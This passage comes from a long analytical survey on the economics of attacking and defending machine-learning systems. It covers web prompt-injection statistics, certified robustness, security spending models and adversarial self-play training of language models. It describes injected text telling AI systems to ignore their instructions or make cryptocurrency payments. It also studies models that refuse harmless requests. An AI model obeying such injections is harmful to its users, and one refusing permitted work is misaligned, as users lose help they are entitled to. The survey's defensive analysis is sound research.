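| Expose an automated visitor | 3,096 |
| Override its instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Many of these attackers are site owners who want to keep AI systems away from their content. They also copy each other heavily, since 54 templates account for 95 per cent of the injections. The most common template tells the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers.

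The injections seldom work. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, the smaller models followed them at most 8 per cent of the time when given a page as plain text. When the format preserved the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent. Attackers may still be acting rationally, because adding a line to a page takes almost no effort and failure usually goes unpunished. Under those conditions, the 2021 cost game predicts that an attack is worthwhile at almost any success rate.

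*AI threats in the wild* (Google, 2026) reached similar conclusions from several monthly versions of the same archive. Google's researchers found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results and efforts to turn AI systems away. The few attempts to steal data were crude, and attackers had not widely adopted the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025. But malicious injections rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026.

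Signs of attacks for profit followed. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

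The 2022 picture therefore still describes the methods that researchers observe, which require few resources and are mostly crude. It is less reliable as a forecast, because criminals are now investing in a kind of attack that until recently came from pranksters and site owners. There is less new evidence about older kinds of classifier. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detectors of network break-ins, states that no concrete evidence shows a real attacker using gradients, but it repeats this claim from earlier research.

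### The case for assuming the strongest attacker

Supporters of worst-case testing can accept this evidence and still deny that defenders should prepare for weak attackers, mainly because attackers adapt. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of defences for language models that look up documents before answering, describes how researchers examined nine earlier neural-network defences, all accepted at one conference. Seven had made the gradient useless to attackers without making the model's decisions any harder to change, and attacks tailored to each defence broke them. Tests of 13 more defences had the same outcome. Goodfellow explains that hiding the gradient fails because an attacker can prepare inputs on a different model and send those to the defended one.

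Attackers also learn from research. According to AI Village's *The Spherical Cow of ML Security*, an essay by a practitioner, after one paper brought together much of the work on malware detection, malware authors more often compressed or scrambled their programs, or added references to harmless code that the programs never use.

A second argument is that attacks take fewer resources as tools for them spread. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated because AI agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers are using AI to automate their work. Attackers also don't need gradients to exploit the weaknesses that gradients reveal. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps the best result and repeats, a strategy much like that of a gradient attack.

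Finally, defenders may be missing the attacks they say don't happen. If the 100 phishing pages were a random sample and none involved gradients, the true share would probably be below 3 per cent. But that estimate assumes reviewers can recognise a gradient-based attack, and Apruzzese and colleagues say it is extremely difficult to tell one from an educated guess. They admit that real attackers may be using gradients without anyone being able to prove it. The web scans have a similar weakness, because they search for familiar phrases that a careful attacker would avoid.

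### The replies

Apruzzese and colleagues agree that researchers may assume an attacker who knows everything, but they object to companies setting priorities on that assumption, because common attacks already get through and security tests are expensive. Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, made the same point in a July 2022 public exchange, which they reproduce.

Berlin also answered the argument about cheap tools. Calculating an alteration takes little computation, but building a tool whose attacks vary enough to leave no common trace is expensive. Berlin bet that if criminals used most published attacks on a large scale, Sophos would block them within a few hours and force the attackers to rewrite their tool. This reply works well for mass attacks but is weaker for an attack on a single target, which may be over before anyone sees a pattern. It will also become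 weaker if AI makes rewriting the tool cheap.

The argument about undetected attacks has no full answer. But it supports better detection more clearly than it supports any particular defence, because attackers could be doing many different things unseen and a defender can't pay to stop them all. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore call for forensic methods that can show how an attacker made a given input.

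Many "worst-case" tests leave out attacks that real attackers use. A typical test lets the attacker change each pixel only slightly, but some phishers stretch or remove a logo, which changes the image more than the test allows. Goodfellow calls this kind of test a toy game that is useful for basic research because it is clear and hard to win, but says it doesn't model real security problems.

### What a certificate guarantees

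Certified robustness is an attempt to end the cycle of broken defences. A certified classifier returns a radius r with each answer and guarantees that no input change smaller than r would alter the answer, whatever method the attacker uses.

One way to obtain the radius is randomised smoothing. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each and lets the classifier vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the radius is

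r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

where p₁ is a cautious low estimate of the winning label's share of the vote, p₂ is a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90 and 10 per cent, r is about 0.64, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, argue that certified robustness guarantees less than it seems to. A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. A classifier that gave every input the same label could certify all its answers. An input that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate, even though the classifier's answer is wrong.

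If a classifier certifies a photograph's label within a radius of 0.64, and attackers can't change a photograph by more than 0.5, the label must be the one that the original would have received. If they can change it by 2, the certified photograph may be a successful attack. The radius is therefore informative only alongside a limit on what the attacker can do. The mathematics doesn't supply that limit, so a defender has to work it out from the attacker's costs and opportunities.

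The distance measure matters too. The radius in this example limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so an attacker who changes them all equally can change each by at most 0.64/√3072, or about 0.012, which is about 3 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Rotating the photograph slightly can change many of the numbers by far more, although a person would hardly notice. Certificates against altered inputs also don't cover poisoning or model extraction.

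Certificates can even help attackers, who can skip searching within the certified radius. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing the radius only to people with trusted access to the model.

They accept the objection that partial protection is still better than none, but they expect owners who hear the word "guarantee" to neglect other measures, and they warn of "security theater". They support this claim about behavior with reasoning and a comparison with privacy guarantees, and give no data on people who use certified models.

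Certificates are more useful in testing, where the defender knows the correct labels. The share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5 is a lower limit on its accuracy against every attack within that distance, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

### Measuring, deploying and preparing

Much of this dispute comes from treating three decisions as one: what to measure in the laboratory, what to deploy today and what to prepare for.

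In laboratory tests, the attacker should know the defence and be free to change strategy, because weaker tests failed to expose defences that only hid their gradients. Researchers should also record the resources each successful attack required, which a worst-case result alone doesn't show. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest estimating human effort from the time it takes to write an attack's code, which software projects' change records can help to show, though they call this measure imperfect.

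Decisions about deployment should start with the attacks that defenders already see, unless a single successful attack would be ruinous. AI Village proposes that contracts for learned systems specify the system's accuracy, how it will be measured and how quickly the vendor must repair the system when it falls short. The measurement has to cover the cases that matter to the customer. A scanner that misses only one malware sample in 20,000 overall may still miss one ransomware sample in 100.

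The promise to repair matters most when a problem has no permanent fix. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes prompt injection as such a problem.

Preparation depends on how attackers' costs and gains will change, and past forecasts of this have been poor. In 2020 the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30 per cent of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples. The searches of the incident database in August 2022 found only a handful of possible cases, though such databases record few ordinary cyberattacks of any kind. Google's 32 per cent rise in three months would triple the figure within a year if it continued, but two measurements are too few to establish a trend.

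A defender who can't predict when stronger attacks will arrive can compare how long a defence takes to build with how long attackers would need to adopt a new method. If a hardened model takes a year to develop and criminals can copy a published attack in a week, waiting for the first incident leaves the system exposed for most of that year. A defender who develops and tests the model in advance avoids this delay, and can wait to deploy it until the attacks come, which avoids its extra errors on clean inputs in the meantime.

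## How much to spend on finding and repairing flaws

A defender who prepares for attacks has to decide how much to spend. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) gives the standard answer for a firm that protects a set of information, such as a customer list. Its model leaves out how attackers react to the spending, which later models include.

### Spending against a fixed threat

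Gordon and Loeb describe the information by three numbers: the probability t of an attack, the probability v that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more, and the loss λ if it does. Spending z lowers the probability of success from v to S(z, v), and each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. With L standing for tλ, the firm chooses z to maximise

[v − S(z, v)] · L − z

In one example, a successful attack costs the firm L = $400,000. If the firm spends a further z dollars on security, an attack succeeds with probability S = v/(0.00001z + 1), where v is the probability without that spending. If v is 0.5, the firm expects to lose $200,000 without further spending. It does best to spend about $41,000, or 21 per cent of that expected loss, which lowers the probability of success to about 0.35. Beyond that, each extra dollar reduces the expected loss by less than a dollar.

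Gordon and Loeb proved for two families of formulas for S that the best spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss. Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, cite later proofs that the rule holds whenever each extra dollar cuts S by no larger a percentage than the one before. A short argument shows why:

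1. At the best z, the last dollar saves exactly one dollar, so it cuts S by a fraction 1/(SL).
2. Every earlier dollar cut S by at least that fraction, so v is at least S · e^(z/SL).
3. Let x be z/(SL), the ratio of spending to the expected loss that remains. Then z = x · SL, which is at most x · e^(−x) · vL.
4. The largest possible value of x · e^(−x) is 1/e, at x = 1.

The rule can fail if the first dollars achieve little, as when a security measure has a large fixed cost.

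A firm should not always spend the most on its most vulnerable information. In the second family of formulas, protection becomes very expensive when the vulnerability v is high. With the same $400,000 and productivity of spending, the firm should spend only if v is between about 12 and 70 per cent. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a firm trying to sell one of its units. So many people may know about the sale that monitoring them all would cost more than it saves.

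The firm in this model can't change t, the probability of an attack. According to the Robert H. Smith School of Business's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026), Gordon, Loeb and a colleague still recommend the 37 per cent limit for AI-driven threats, and advise firms to keep updating the probability. An updated probability reflects how attackers have behaved so far, but the firm also needs to know how they would react to the spending it is considering.

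### An attacker who counts the attempts

Ebel and Mitra turn the problem into a Stackelberg game, like those for classifiers. The defender spends first, and the attacker then chooses how many times to attack the improved system. If each attempt succeeds with probability s and costs c, and a breach is worth G, then y attempts earn the attacker

G · [1 − (1 − s)^y] − cy

on average. Attacking stops paying once s is at or below 1 − e^(−c/G). Ebel and Mitra call the cost of lowering s to that level the price of deterrence.

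In one of their examples, a breach costs the defender 10 and earns the attacker 10, an attempt costs 1, and s is 0.75/(z + 1). The table applies their formulas to three levels of spending. The middle level is optimal in Gordon and Loeb's model for a defender who expects exactly one attempt.

| Defender spends | Success rate per attempt | Attempts | Probability of a breach | Defender's total cost |
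|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 1.9 | 93% | 9.3 |
| 1.74 | 27% | 3.6 | 69% | 8.6 |
| 6.88 | 9.5% | 0 | 0% | 6.9 |

Moderate spending almost doubles the number of attempts, because the attacker needs more of them to break in and a breach is still worth the effort. Full deterrence costs 92 per cent of the 7.5 that the defender would expect to lose to a single attempt, but is still the cheapest of the three options. Ebel and Mitra find that a defender may rationally spend up to the whole potential loss.

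In Ebel and Mitra's model, the defender's best choice is always one of three options, which are to pay for full deterrence, spend a moderate amount or spend nothing. If the system starts out only slightly weaker, the best choice can switch from full deterrence to spending nothing, because deterrence then costs more than the loss it would prevent. A defender close to this switch needs good estimates of G and c, and Ebel and Mitra note that an opponent could gain by spreading false ones.

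### When repeated repair covers every attack

In both models, money lowers a single number that stands for the weakness of the whole system. Majumdar and Chavan model the work that the money pays for. In each round, testers look for attacks that succeed against an AI system, and engineers repair what the testers find. An attack can be a prompt, a conversation, or a prompt together with the documents and tools available to the model. Majumdar and Chavan make three assumptions:

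- Each open attack has at least a probability ε of discovery in every round.
- Engineers repair each attack that testers find before the next round.
- Later updates preserve all earlier repairs.

Any one attack then stays open for t rounds with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^t. With N attacks, the probability that at least one is still open is at most

N · (1 − ε)^t

The chance that some attack remains undiscovered falls towards zero as testing continues, so the defender eventually covers every attack. If there are N attacks and each has a chance ε of being discovered in a round, ln(N/δ)/ε rounds are enough to cover them all with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 attacks and both ε and δ at 1 per cent, that is about 1,150 rounds. A million attacks would take about 1,840 rounds at the same ε, but 1,000 attacks with ε at 0.1 per cent would take about 11,500. The number of rounds needed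 therefore depends more on how seldom testers find the hardest attacks than on how many attacks there are.

Finding and repairing flaws takes fewer rounds of testing when each repair stops a whole family of attacks. Suppose testers pick one attack at random from the same 1,000 in each round. If each repair stops only the attack they found, stopping all 1,000 takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks form 50 families of 20 and each repair stops a whole family, stopping them all takes about 225 rounds.

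Testers can also look for an attack less often over time and still be certain to find it eventually, provided their chances of finding it in each round add up to infinity. If the chance in round t is 1/(t + 1), the attack survives n rounds with probability 1/(n + 1), which falls to zero. If the chance is 1/(t + 1)², the attack has a probability of 1/2 of never being found, so even a good testing tool can fail if the defender cuts back on using it too quickly.

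The results change if the set of attacks keeps growing, for example because newer models accept longer conversations. The defender still covers each attack eventually after it becomes possible, but may never reach a round in which all attacks are covered. Suppose the attacks are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and the defender covers one more in each round. After a million rounds, attack 1,000,001 is still open, and so are all the attacks after it.

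### The argument against fixed guardrails

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that no fixed set of guardrails, the rules and filters that stop a model from answering forbidden requests, can withstand every prompt. The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth:

1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt with harmless text.
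2. Choose a large number n. Only finitely many programs are n bits long or shorter, so there are forbidden prompts that no program of that length can print.
3. Suppose a checker could verify this fact about some forbidden prompt. A program could then go through all prompts and proofs until the checker accepted one, and print that prompt.
4. The program consists of a fixed set of instructions plus the number n, so for large n it is much shorter than n bits. It prints a prompt that no such short program can print, which is a contradiction.

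Therefore, no checker can verify every truth about forbidden prompts. This does not prove Vassilev's conclusion that some harmful prompts will evade any guardrails. The unverifiable truths concern how short a program could print a prompt, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing that. A filter that blocked everything would stop all harmful prompts, though it would be useless. Vassilev's practical argument is more persuasive. People can word a harmful request in countless ways, and even with a limit on length there are far too many prompts to test.

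Majumdar and Chavan accept the conclusion but reply that it applies only to defences that stay fixed. Each version may miss some attack, but the next version can stop that attack and miss another. Vassilev also recommends searching for new attacks and updating the guardrails to cover them. In NIST's June 2026 account of the proof, he describes the goal as a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". Whether a defender can reach that state depends on what each side spends and gains.

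### A race to find the flaw

The second half of Majumdar and Chavan's paper models this as a race. A system has a flaw that neither side has found. The defender first chooses m, the rate at which its testers would find and remove the flaw, and μ, the rate at which its engineers would repair the system after a successful attack. The attacker observes both and chooses a search effort a, which finds the flaw at a rate of ra. The attacker wins the race with probability

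p = ra/(ra + m)

and can then use the flaw for 1/μ units of time on average. If access is worth b per unit of time and effort costs c per unit, the attacker's expected utility is

(b/μ) · ra/(ra + m) − ca

The attacker adds effort until one more unit would earn only what it costs. Majumdar and Chavan combine the attacker's circumstances into a single number, θ = br/c, the value of access times search productivity divided by search cost. At the attacker's best response,

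ra = √(θm/μ) − m and p = 1 − √(mμ/θ)

Once m · μ reaches θ, both expressions are zero and the attacker doesn't search. The defender can reach this deterrence threshold by finding flaws faster, repairing them faster, or both, because an attacker gains little from a flaw that engineers will soon fix.

Suppose θ is 4, both of the defender's rates start at 1, and each unit of compromised time costs the defender 10. The probability of compromise is then 1 − √(1/4) = 0.5, and the expected loss is 5. If the repair rate stays at 1, the defender's best choice depends on the price of raising the discovery rate by one unit:

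| Price per unit | Discovery rate chosen | Probability of compromise | Spending | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.5625 | 0.375 | 1.125 | 3.75 | 4.875 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

A defender who knows exactly how to deter every attacker may still be right not to do so, depending on the price of discovery. At a price of 3, even the first small improvement costs more than it saves. At 2, the defender buys some discovery and accepts the remaining risk, because full deterrence would cost 6 and prevent a loss of only 5. Full deterrence becomes the best choice once the price falls to 1.25.

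As in Ebel and Mitra's model, better defence can make the attacker work harder. With θ at 4 and a repair rate of 1, the attacker's search rate and chance of success are:

| Defender's discovery rate | Attacker's search rate | Probability of compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

When the discovery rate rises from 0.25 to 1, the attacker raises its search rate by a third to keep up but succeeds less often. The attacker searches at the same rate in the first and third rows but is three times as likely to succeed in the first. The defender would therefore learn little about its security by counting attempted attacks.

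### Paying for repair as well

Deterrence may cost less if the defender can also buy faster repair. If each unit increase in the discovery or repair rate costs 1, raising both rates from 1 to 2 reaches the threshold of 4 for a total of 2, while reaching it by raising the discovery rate alone costs 3.

Where full deterrence is too expensive, cheaper repair can shorten compromises without making them less likely. Suppose discovery costs 2 per unit and the price of repair falls from 4 to 3. The defender then buys more repair and less discovery. The probability of compromise stays at 0.375, but the expected compromised time falls from 0.29 to 0.25 because each compromise ends sooner. A company that reported only its number of incidents would not record this improvement.

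These results depend on the attacker knowing how fast the defender finds and repairs flaws, but companies rarely publish this. The game also assumes the system has only one flaw. In a system with many flaws, like Anderson's program with a million bugs, the attacker's r is large, because the attacker can use any flaw, and the defender's m is small.

### When searching gets cheaper

AI tools that find flaws can raise an attacker's productivity r, lower the cost c of searching, or both. A tenfold gain in either raises θ from 4 to 40 in the example. What follows depends on how much the same tools help the defender:

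| Who benefits from tools that search ten times as fast | θ | Defender's discovery rate | Probability of compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Attacker only | 40 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Both sides | 40 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Both sides, but the defender removes flaws no faster | 40 | 1.8 | about 0.79 |

The gains cancel in the third row because the probability depends only on the ratio of m · μ to θ. But m is the rate at which the defender both finds and removes the flaw, while the attacker only has to find it. The last row assumes that the defender used to spend half the time finding a flaw and half removing it. If finding takes a tenth as long and removal time doesn't change, the whole process is only 1.8 times as fast.

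Cheaper searching can also lead a defender to spend nothing. In the example, the defender bought full deterrence at a price of 1 per unit. If θ rises to 40 and nothing else changes, full deterrence would cost 39 to prevent an expected loss of 8.4. Even the first small improvement in discovery would cost more than it saves, so the defender buys nothing. If AI also cuts the price of discovery to 0.1 per unit, full deterrence costs 3.9 and is again the best choice.

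Majumdar and Chavan varied the attacker's cost in a similar example, where the defender paid invented prices of 0.6 per unit of discovery and 1.2 per unit of repair. When effort cost the attacker 0.6 or more, the defender did best to deter attacks. At 0.25, the defender bought both discovery and repair, but attacks continued. At 0.125, it bought only repair, and its total cost was 4.10, compared with 6.57 for a defender who could buy only discovery. Repair is the better investment when the attacker is likely to find the flaw first anyway, because it shortens the damage.

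In Bono's *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), attackers have a second advantage because AI may also help them find ways around existing defences. Suppose a defence has cut the probability of a breach from 50 to 20 per cent. In Bono's formula, AI that doubles the strength of attacks raises the probability to 33 per cent, and AI that also halves the defence's effectiveness raises it to 44 per cent. Defenders can use AI to attack their own systems first, but Bono expects this to cancel only part of the attackers' advantage. An attacker can use a flaw straight away, whereas a defender has to turn each discovery into a change that doesn't interrupt the service or break other software.

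### Whether repairs keep up

Evidence from 2026 supports Bono's point about repairs. In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which companies and open-source projects use its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20 per cent of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026. By October, Anthropic had collected more than 29,000 possible flaws, but people had reviewed only about 6,000.

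Repairs came even more slowly. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) counted 26,153 findings in early September, of which Anthropic's public records marked 202 as fixed. Two months later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings and 217 fixed, an increase of almost 12,000 findings and 15 repairs.

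Dividing the 217 fixes by the 37,966 findings exaggerates the failure to repair, because maintainers hadn't yet heard about most of the findings. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, counts 4,866 flaws reported to maintainers but not yet fixed, so maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent of the flaws they knew about. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own software and don't appear in these records. The true repair rate is therefore unknown, but the backlog for open-source software is growing.

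Some findings also turn out not to be flaws. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Checking such reports takes time that maintainers could spend on repairs.

Maintainers could also ask AI to write the repairs. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two leading models from mid-2026 on six serious flaws, and few of the repairs succeeded. The models often blocked only some of the ways to reach a flaw, or added code that passed the tests without fixing the cause. Some repairs changed how the program behaved. The researchers chose complex flaws, so the models may do better on simple ones.

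Majumdar and Chavan's coverage result still holds when some repairs fail, but only if the failed repairs don't undo earlier ones. If one repair in five works, the expected wait for a successful repair is five times as long, but the defender still covers every attack eventually.

All of this evidence concerns ordinary software, and the guardrails of a language model may be easier or harder to repair. A defender can add a newly found jailbreak to a filter's training data without rewriting any code. But a blocked prompt may still work when reworded, whereas a conventional bug has a specific location in the code. Majumdar and Chavan also cite research showing that further training can weaken a model's earlier safety training, which would contradict the assumption that repairs last.

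They propose that defenders check that assumption by keeping a growing list of attacks that every new version must block and a list of harmless prompts that it must allow. Without the second list, a filter that blocked everything would pass. Models whose answers vary randomly also need repeated tests. An attack that still works one time in 20 will fail a single retest 95 per cent of the time, and it takes 59 failures in a row to be 95 per cent confident that its success rate is below one in 20.

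## Games between attackers and language models

Majumdar and Chavan's coverage result does not specify who does the testing. For a language model, a second model can do it by writing requests meant to draw out harmful answers. If the first model trains on those requests while the second keeps looking for new ones, the two are playing a game, a setup researchers call self-play.

### What free text changes

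In most of the games so far, the attacker was penalized for each change to an input or could move it only a limited distance. Text has no natural measure of distance. Changing a few words can turn a question about how to stop a dog eating chocolate into one about how to get it to eat some, while two requests for the same recipe may have no words in common. Games with language models therefore tend to let the attacking model reword a given request freely as long as the intent stays the same.

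A conversation also has many turns, so an attacker can react to each reply. While a spam filter can only block or deliver a message, a language model can refuse, comply, or give a harmless answer to a harmful request. Refusing is nearly always safe, but it denies help to users whose requests were harmless.

### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, treat the contest as a zero-sum game. The attacker sends a prompt x, the defender returns a response y, and a judge model gives the pair a score r(x, y) between −1 and 1. A harmful response scores −1, a refusal 0, and a safe and useful response more than 0. The defender wants the highest average score and the attacker the lowest:

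min over attackers of [max over defenders of (average r(x, y))]

At a Nash equilibrium, the defender's average score is at least 0 on every possible prompt. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the equilibrium defender averages less than 0 on some prompt. An attacker could send that prompt every time, so the equilibrium attacker must do at least as well and also hold the defender below 0.
2. A defender who refuses everything scores 0 against any attacker.
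3. The equilibrium defender would therefore gain by refusing everything, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

Liu and colleagues state the conclusion more strongly, that the response to every prompt is safe. This follows if the defender always gives the same response to the same prompt, but language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose there are only two prompts. The best possible score is 0 on the first, for refusing, and 1 on the second, for a useful answer. A harmful answer to the second scores −1. The defender refuses the first prompt and answers the second usefully 60 per cent of the time and harmfully 40 per cent of the time, for an average of 0.2. The attacker wants the lowest average score, so it always sends the first prompt. The defender then gains nothing by improving its answers to the second, so this is a Nash equilibrium. A real attacker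 would keep sending the second prompt until the model gave a harmful answer, because the attacker loses nothing when an answer is harmless.

### A guarantee for every response

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) points out this weakness and uses a stricter definition, subgame-perfect equilibrium. It treats the game as sequential, since the defender sees the prompt before responding. In this equilibrium, the defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends.

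The guarantee then covers each individual response. Any response the defender gives with positive probability must earn the highest available score, or the defender could do better by dropping it. Refusing scores at least 0, so each of these responses must too. In the example, the defender would have to drop the harmful answers to the second prompt.

This proof does not use the attacker's strategy. A defender that responded perfectly to every prompt would be safe with or without an opponent. The attacking model matters because nobody can train on every prompt, and it determines which prompts the defending model is trained on.

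### How the models train

Both teams train with rewards that count needless refusals as well as harm. If each of the two parts counts for 1, the defending model receives:

| | Refuses | Answers harmlessly | Answers harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| **Harmless request** | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The attacking model receives the opposite of the defending model's reward, so it also gains when the defending model refuses a harmless request. A real attacker would not gain from such a refusal, but this reward makes the attacking model look for both kinds of error, refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones.

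The table implies a threshold like the one in Dalvi and colleagues' spam filter. If the defending model assigns probability p to a request being harmful, refusing earns 2p on average and complying earns 2 − 4p, so refusing is better when p is above one third. The threshold in the earlier spam filter example was higher, at about 85 per cent, because a false positive was the worse error there.

In Liu and colleagues' version, each round of training works as follows:

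1. The model draws requests from a set of 26,000, half of them harmful. In the attacker's role, it rewords half of each kind and leaves the rest unchanged.
2. The same model, now in the defender's role, responds. Neither role sees the other's private reasoning.
3. A judge model called WildGuard labels whether the prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether it was a refusal.
4. A training step makes responses with above-average rewards more likely, and the updated model starts the next round.

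An extra reward encourages the attacking role to preserve the original intent. The training also includes ordinary questions and answers. In an automated comparison with a GPT-4 model's answers, a 14-billion-parameter model won 36.9 per cent of the time before training, 21.0 per cent after self-play alone and 38.1 per cent after self-play with the ordinary examples.

Wen and colleagues train two separate models, because opposite goals pull a single model's parameters in conflicting directions. They first teach the attacking model to reword requests, since an ordinary model mostly refuses to do so. Then they train the two models in turn, each against a frozen version of the other. At each step, the model in training produces several outputs for the same input, and the outputs that score above the group's average become more likely.

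### Measured changes in safety and helpfulness

Wen and colleagues tested both methods on Qwen2.5 models, with Qwen3Guard as the judge. WildGuardTest and WildJailbreak include disguised harmful requests, and XSTest includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. All figures are percentages.

| Model and measure | Original | Liu and colleagues | Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, harmful answers on WildGuardTest | 36.5 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
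| 7B, harmful answers on WildJailbreak | 70.1 | 44.2 | 19.8 |
| 7B, harmless XSTest requests answered | 94.0 | 90.4 | 94.5 |
| 7B, wins in answer comparison | 33.7 | 34.3 | 33.2 |
| 14B, harmful answers on WildGuardTest | 22.8 | 6.5 | 0.9 |
| 14B, harmful answers on WildJailbreak | 58.3 | 40.2 | 7.6 |
| 14B, harmless XSTest requests answered | 93.6 | 92.4 | 88.8 |
| 14B, wins in answer comparison | 38.1 | 42.5 | 31.0 |

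Liu and colleagues' own tests, which used WildGuard as the judge, showed a similar improvement for their method. Harmful answers on WildJailbreak fell from 86.4 to 48.9 per cent for the smaller model. Wen and colleagues say their method doesn't compromise helpfulness. That fits the results for the smaller model but not the larger one, which refused 11.2 per cent of the harmless XSTest requests, up from 6.4 per cent, and lost 7 points in the comparison of answers.

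The two teams also found different benefits from an adapting opponent. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the 14B model gave harmful answers to 37.2 per cent of WildJailbreak requests after self-play, compared with 50.5 per cent after training on a fixed set of attacks, and both versions answered about 97 per cent of harmless XSTest requests. In Wen and colleagues' tests of the 7B model, the adapting opponent mainly prevented needless refusals. Training against a frozen attacking model led to fewer harmful answers than the full game (12.7 against 19.8 per cent), but the resulting model answered only 81.2 per cent of the harmless XSTest requests.

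Attacks over several turns still worked after training. Wen and colleagues gave an automated attacker ten plans for each harmful aim. At least one plan worked for 94.9 per cent of the aims against the original 7B model and for 85.4 per cent against the trained model.

### When refusing everything is an equilibrium

These rewards count needless refusals for a reason. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, prove that without such a term, refusing everything is an equilibrium. In their game, the defender scores −1 if a malicious user's conversation ends in harm and 0 otherwise, and the attacker scores the opposite. They assume that a conversation made up entirely of refusals does no harm. The proof is short:

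1. A defender who refuses everything scores 0 against every attacker.
2. No defender can score more than 0, so refusing everything is a best response to any attacker.
3. Against this defender, every attacker also scores 0, so no attacker can gain by changing strategy.

When only harm counts, always refusing passes even Wen and colleagues' stricter test for equilibrium, because refusing is a best response to each single prompt. It fails under the rewards in the table above, because an attacker would send a model that always refused only harmless requests. The model would then score 0 and could gain by answering them.

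*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) had already found a related problem in games where one model plays both attacker and defender. Training can reach equilibria ranging from a model that always refuses to a nearly ideal defender, so reaching an equilibrium doesn't show that the model is useful. The paper proposes freezing the shared model and training a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, for each role. This stops training for one role from overwriting the other's parameters, but it doesn't change what the game rewards.

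The details of a reward therefore matter. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), a judge scores the safety of responses from 1 to 5 and gives the best score to refusals and safe redirections. That score alone does not discourage needless refusals. Even with a penalty for them, a model can learn to refuse too often. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning step, a Llama model answered only 52.8 per cent of harmless requests worded to look like attacks, compared with 93.6 per cent under the full method.

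### Helpfulness under a safety constraint

The remedy in *Reflections and Fragments* is to require safety and then maximise helpfulness:

max over defenders who never allow harm of [min over honest users' aims of (expected helpfulness)]

Refusing everything meets the requirement but scores 0, so any equally safe defender that gives every honest user some help is better. The game therefore penalizes false positives again, as in the spam filter. However, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a single harmful answer. If one in a million people who ask a certain question would use the answer to cause harm, and the defender can't tell which ones, it has to refuse everyone who asks, whereas with the rewards in the table it would answer.

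The minimum in the formula causes another difficulty. If a toxicologist needs an answer to the same question a poisoner would ask, no safe defender can help the toxicologist. The minimum is then 0 for every safe defender, and refusing everything is again among the best choices. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every answer an honest user needs is safe to give. A defender could also average over honest users instead of taking the minimum, so that one impossible case wouldn't cancel the value of helping everyone else.

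### Harm spread over many turns

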